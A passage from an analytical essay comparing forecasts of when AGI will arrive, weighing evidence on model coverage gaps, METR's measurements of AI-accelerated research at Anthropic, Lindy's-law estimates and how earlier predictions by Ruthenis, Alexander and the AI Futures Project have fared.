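The date depends less on the size of the gap than on how fast it closes. If models lacked 80% instead of 40%, they would need one more halving, so the wait would be four years instead of three if the gap halves every year, or twenty instead of fifteen if it halves every five years. A forecaster who has the gap wrong by a factor of two can therefore still be nearly right about the date, but a fivefold error in the rate could turn a predicted wait of three years into fifteen.

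Real gaps can also close unevenly. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, at least in the more generous test setup. A gap in touch might last for years, then close quickly once someone collects the data. The last 5% could also contain something that matters more than the rest combined, such as retaining what one has learned.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires a little over seven doublings, which would take 4.2 years at the historical pace and 2.7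 years at the 2025 pace. The tasks are mostly about software, though, and fast progress there doesn't imply fast progress in domains where models have less to learn from.

### Forecasts of a long wait

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that models' coverage is thin everywhere. On this account, a model can solve only the problems whose solutions are in its training data and a small neighbourhood of problems around each one. It can therefore be excellent at one task and useless at another so similar that anyone who could do the first could do the second. Long projects are especially hard, because each step takes the work further from anything the model has memorized. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in fixed environments, but expected the models to fail badly elsewhere.

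Ruthenis thought that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and put the wait at 5 to 15 years. A person who thinks that models are competent only at scattered points can therefore still expect AGI by 2040, because the date depends on how soon someone has the missing ideas.

Wyeth originally gave a more mechanical reason for doubt. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the network does a fixed amount of computation for each one, so Wyeth concluded that the model could hardly deliberate over a longer stretch. A reader objected that training also rewards a model for working something out at one position if the result helps it predict much later tokens. Wyeth conceded that this undermined "a fairly load-bearing part" of the argument. Another reader then restored some of the argument by pointing out that, although later positions can use earlier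 results, no chain of computation inside the network can be longer than its number of layers unless the model writes something down.

Wyeth still expected written chains of thought to disappoint, reasoning that useful deliberation requires goal-directed thinking and that developers probably did not know how to train it. Wyeth therefore assumed that models lacked a kind of thinking, not just competence in some domains. Wyeth also doubted that models could manage a project that would take an average employee a week or a month.

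Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a different reason for expecting a long wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Yet Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be a big gain in coverage within a year.

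Erdil doubts what happens next in many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. These forecasts rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI research with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

### Waiting for a new paradigm

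*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if language models are fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, and neither scale nor added tools can make up for it, then dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. For example, an AI that can't schedule a meeting is unlikely to carry out a coup. But the post also mentions that such failures could come from small error rates adding up over many steps, a less fundamental problem that greater reliability would fix.

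One reader of the post added that a missing ingredient would mainly make the date more uncertain. A small system with the ingredient might compete with giant ones that lacked it, so AGI could arrive sooner than forecasts based on scale suggest.

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine more years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years. He gives the smaller advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years and the larger one a 25% chance within five.

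These figures fit a simple formula. If the last advance is T years old, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

T / (T + t).

With T = 9 and t = 3, the formula gives 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Alexander's conclusion that a new paradigm might come soon is therefore sound, but a sceptic could use his rule to show that it might take most of a century. The rule also uses only one fact about AI, a date, and it covers the wait for a single discovery. If AGI needs two in sequence, the wait will be longer.

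Another of Alexander's arguments doesn't depend on the rule. New paradigms have tended to become useful when the old one stopped turning extra scale into better results. As long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk much on an alternative. If progress stalled, they could quickly try the many proposals that already exist, using computing power they have already built. Alexander therefore thinks that extending the current trend is the best way to forecast, even if language models never become AGI. This argument applies to gaps in coverage only if one of the existing proposals would fill them.

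### Forecasts of a short wait

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts from November 2026. It focuses on a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, which an AI company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the group's forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

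The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
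| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use information from the same company. None of the methods measures coverage. The group assumes that AI will become good at AI research first and that everything else will follow.

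Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, makes the same assumption but explains it more fully. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel describes changing his mind over three months. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

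Patel (2026) did not change position on coverage in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to critics. Patel still argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

Mathematics changed Patel's mind. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields, but points out that AI solved a famous open problem without that ability. Mathematicians want to understand things, so for them a new concept can be worth more than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can use a trick that works without understanding why. If so, AI research depends less than mathematics does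 on the abilities that models lack. Patel's example is the transformer, which a researcher friend thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

### Whether AI research could widen coverage

These short forecasts share an argument that does not require wide coverage at the start:

1. AI research takes place mostly on computers, and its results are often easy to measure.
2. AI systems are already good at work of this kind and are improving quickly.
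3. Once they do most of the research, they will find better ways of learning, including ways that need less data.
4. Systems that learn in these better ways will acquire the domains and abilities that current models lack.

A system with narrow coverage could build one with wide coverage. A 2024 comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* described this route. Language models would become good enough at searching for new algorithms to find one much better than the transformer, and a model built on that algorithm would repeat the search. Another commenter doubted the first step, because language models seemed very good at retrieving ideas but very bad at searching a domain that was new to them.

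Missing data might slow the process down. Faster research can't by itself produce measurements that nobody has made, such as how wet dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo replies that models will fairly quickly stop needing vast amounts of data once research accelerates. An apprentice baker needs only months of practice with dough, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could get the data it needed from a few robots in a few bakeries. This is a good reply if research finds such a method of learning, but whether it will is part of the disagreement.

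Experiments are another possible limit. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes into people's work and the other half into waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 1.7 times as productive, the project takes

0.5/1.7 + 0.5 ≈ 0.79

of its former time, so it goes only about 1.26 times as fast. To speed up the whole project by 1.7 times, the people would have to be about 5.7 times as productive, and even infinitely fast people could only double the speed. This is one way to see why Lifland and colleagues think that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But the second half need not stay fixed, because a researcher who chooses better experiments can run fewer of them.

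Choosing well takes judgement, which may be what models lack. An AI that produces ten times as many ideas but can't tell which are promising will use most of its computing power on bad ones. Patel would answer that a company can measure whether an idea works. That takes little computing power when a small experiment predicts what will happen in a large model, and a great deal when it doesn't. Judgement matters more in the last step of the argument, where someone has to notice that a model is missing something and think of a way to measure it. A benchmark score gives little help with an ability that no benchmark covers.

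### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed evidence about the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

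On the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

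METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to a doubling as an exponent gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If the measurement is sound, Bayes' rule implies that a result this surprising should change a forecast much more than the reductive claim does.

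*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the report with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

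Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts somewhat against Erdil, but a limit on experiments might not appear when research goes twice as fast and might still appear at ten times the speed. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

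The assessment also did not measure coverage. Benchmarks test only what someone has already thought to test, and models handle "well-specified tasks" best. A company could double its progress on such tasks without adding a new domain. Measurement is becoming less reliable even for the skills that matter in AI research, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

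The companies' figures are consistent with METR's but easier to misread. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. This spending shows how much the researchers used the agents, but not how much they gained from them. Staff surveys don't measure the gains well either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because so few people took part and because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. The mid-2028 date in the AI Futures Project's table relies on reports of this kind.

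Direct evidence is scarcest for judgement. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work suggested that models have poor judgement. Lifland and colleagues get a more favourable result from their full model, in which AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equals that of a median researcher. They inferred this by keeping only the runs that reproduce METR's speed-up, instead of measuring it, so it isn't independent evidence that AI has good judgement. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who is generally sympathetic to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, describes the speed of self-improvement as one of the biggest blank spots in his picture of the future.

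### How earlier forecasts have fared

Alexander ended his 2022 reply to Marcus with five forecasts, each with a probability:

| Forecast | Probability | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model is significantly better than those of 2022, and Marcus admits it | 97% | True of the models |
| Before 2030, a language model makes few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning | 66% | Largely true |
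| AGI, when it comes, descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It also does without symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours, deliberately added by people | 66% | Open |
| It also needs no other paradigm shift beyond the minimum for handling more than short texts | 40% | Open |

The evidence on the second forecast is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better than adults on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems. But when Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer without much reasoning, it still answered most of the riddles as if they contained a trick, even though researchers had removed it. Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that AGI is already here would count the third forecast as correct. The fourth would then depend on whether giving a model a programming language counts as adding a symbolic system, and the fifth would look doubtful, because Alexander's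 own list of landmark discoveries includes two that came after GPT-3.

In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 75% chance that language models would get better at the ARC puzzles and at rearranging blocks as they grew, which has happened. It gave the same chance that GPT-6-generation models with tools would reach 85% on the original ARC puzzles, and GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5%. Its 65% forecast that current methods would lead to original AI research is harder to score, as the post warned, but the figures from Anthropic suggest that it is coming true.

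Ruthenis attached no probabilities to most of the predictions in *A Bear Case*, so we can only check their direction. The prediction that GPT-5 would be a small step was fairly accurate. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that the year's progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but had involved no very large jumps. This was also one of Wyeth's two tests, and the result supported Wyeth's doubts.

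Other predictions did badly. Ruthenis described game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, and expected the underlying weakness to last. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Ruthenis also expected reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked, but that description no longer fits the mathematical results of 2026. The essay did say that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of its predictions might be invalid too. AI has come close enough to solving mathematics that the remaining predictions deserve less confidence than they did in 2025.

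One of the remaining predictions, that reinforcement learning would not carry over to domains where answers are hard to check, has held up better. Proofs and games have definite right answers or goals, but models still fell short on the open-ended work in Epoch AI's test. So the sceptics underestimated how far models would get where success is easy to verify, but they may still be right about other domains.

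Forecasters with short timelines have also had to revise their views. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, the group brought its dates forward sharply for many reasons, the biggest of which was the METR report. Each revision moved the dates earlier, which suggests that the group had been too cautious. The revisions also show that the group's median can move by a year or more within a few months.

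Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions differ enough that events in 2027 could favour one of them. If robots fold laundry at human speed and AI can beat any game on Steam, but the leading companies still depend on human researchers, coverage will have widened without the runaway research that Kokotajlo expects. If a company would rather do without its human researchers while robots are still clumsy, AI research will have turned out to need much less coverage than most other work. The next thing to watch would be how long the AI systems doing that research take to make the robots less clumsy.
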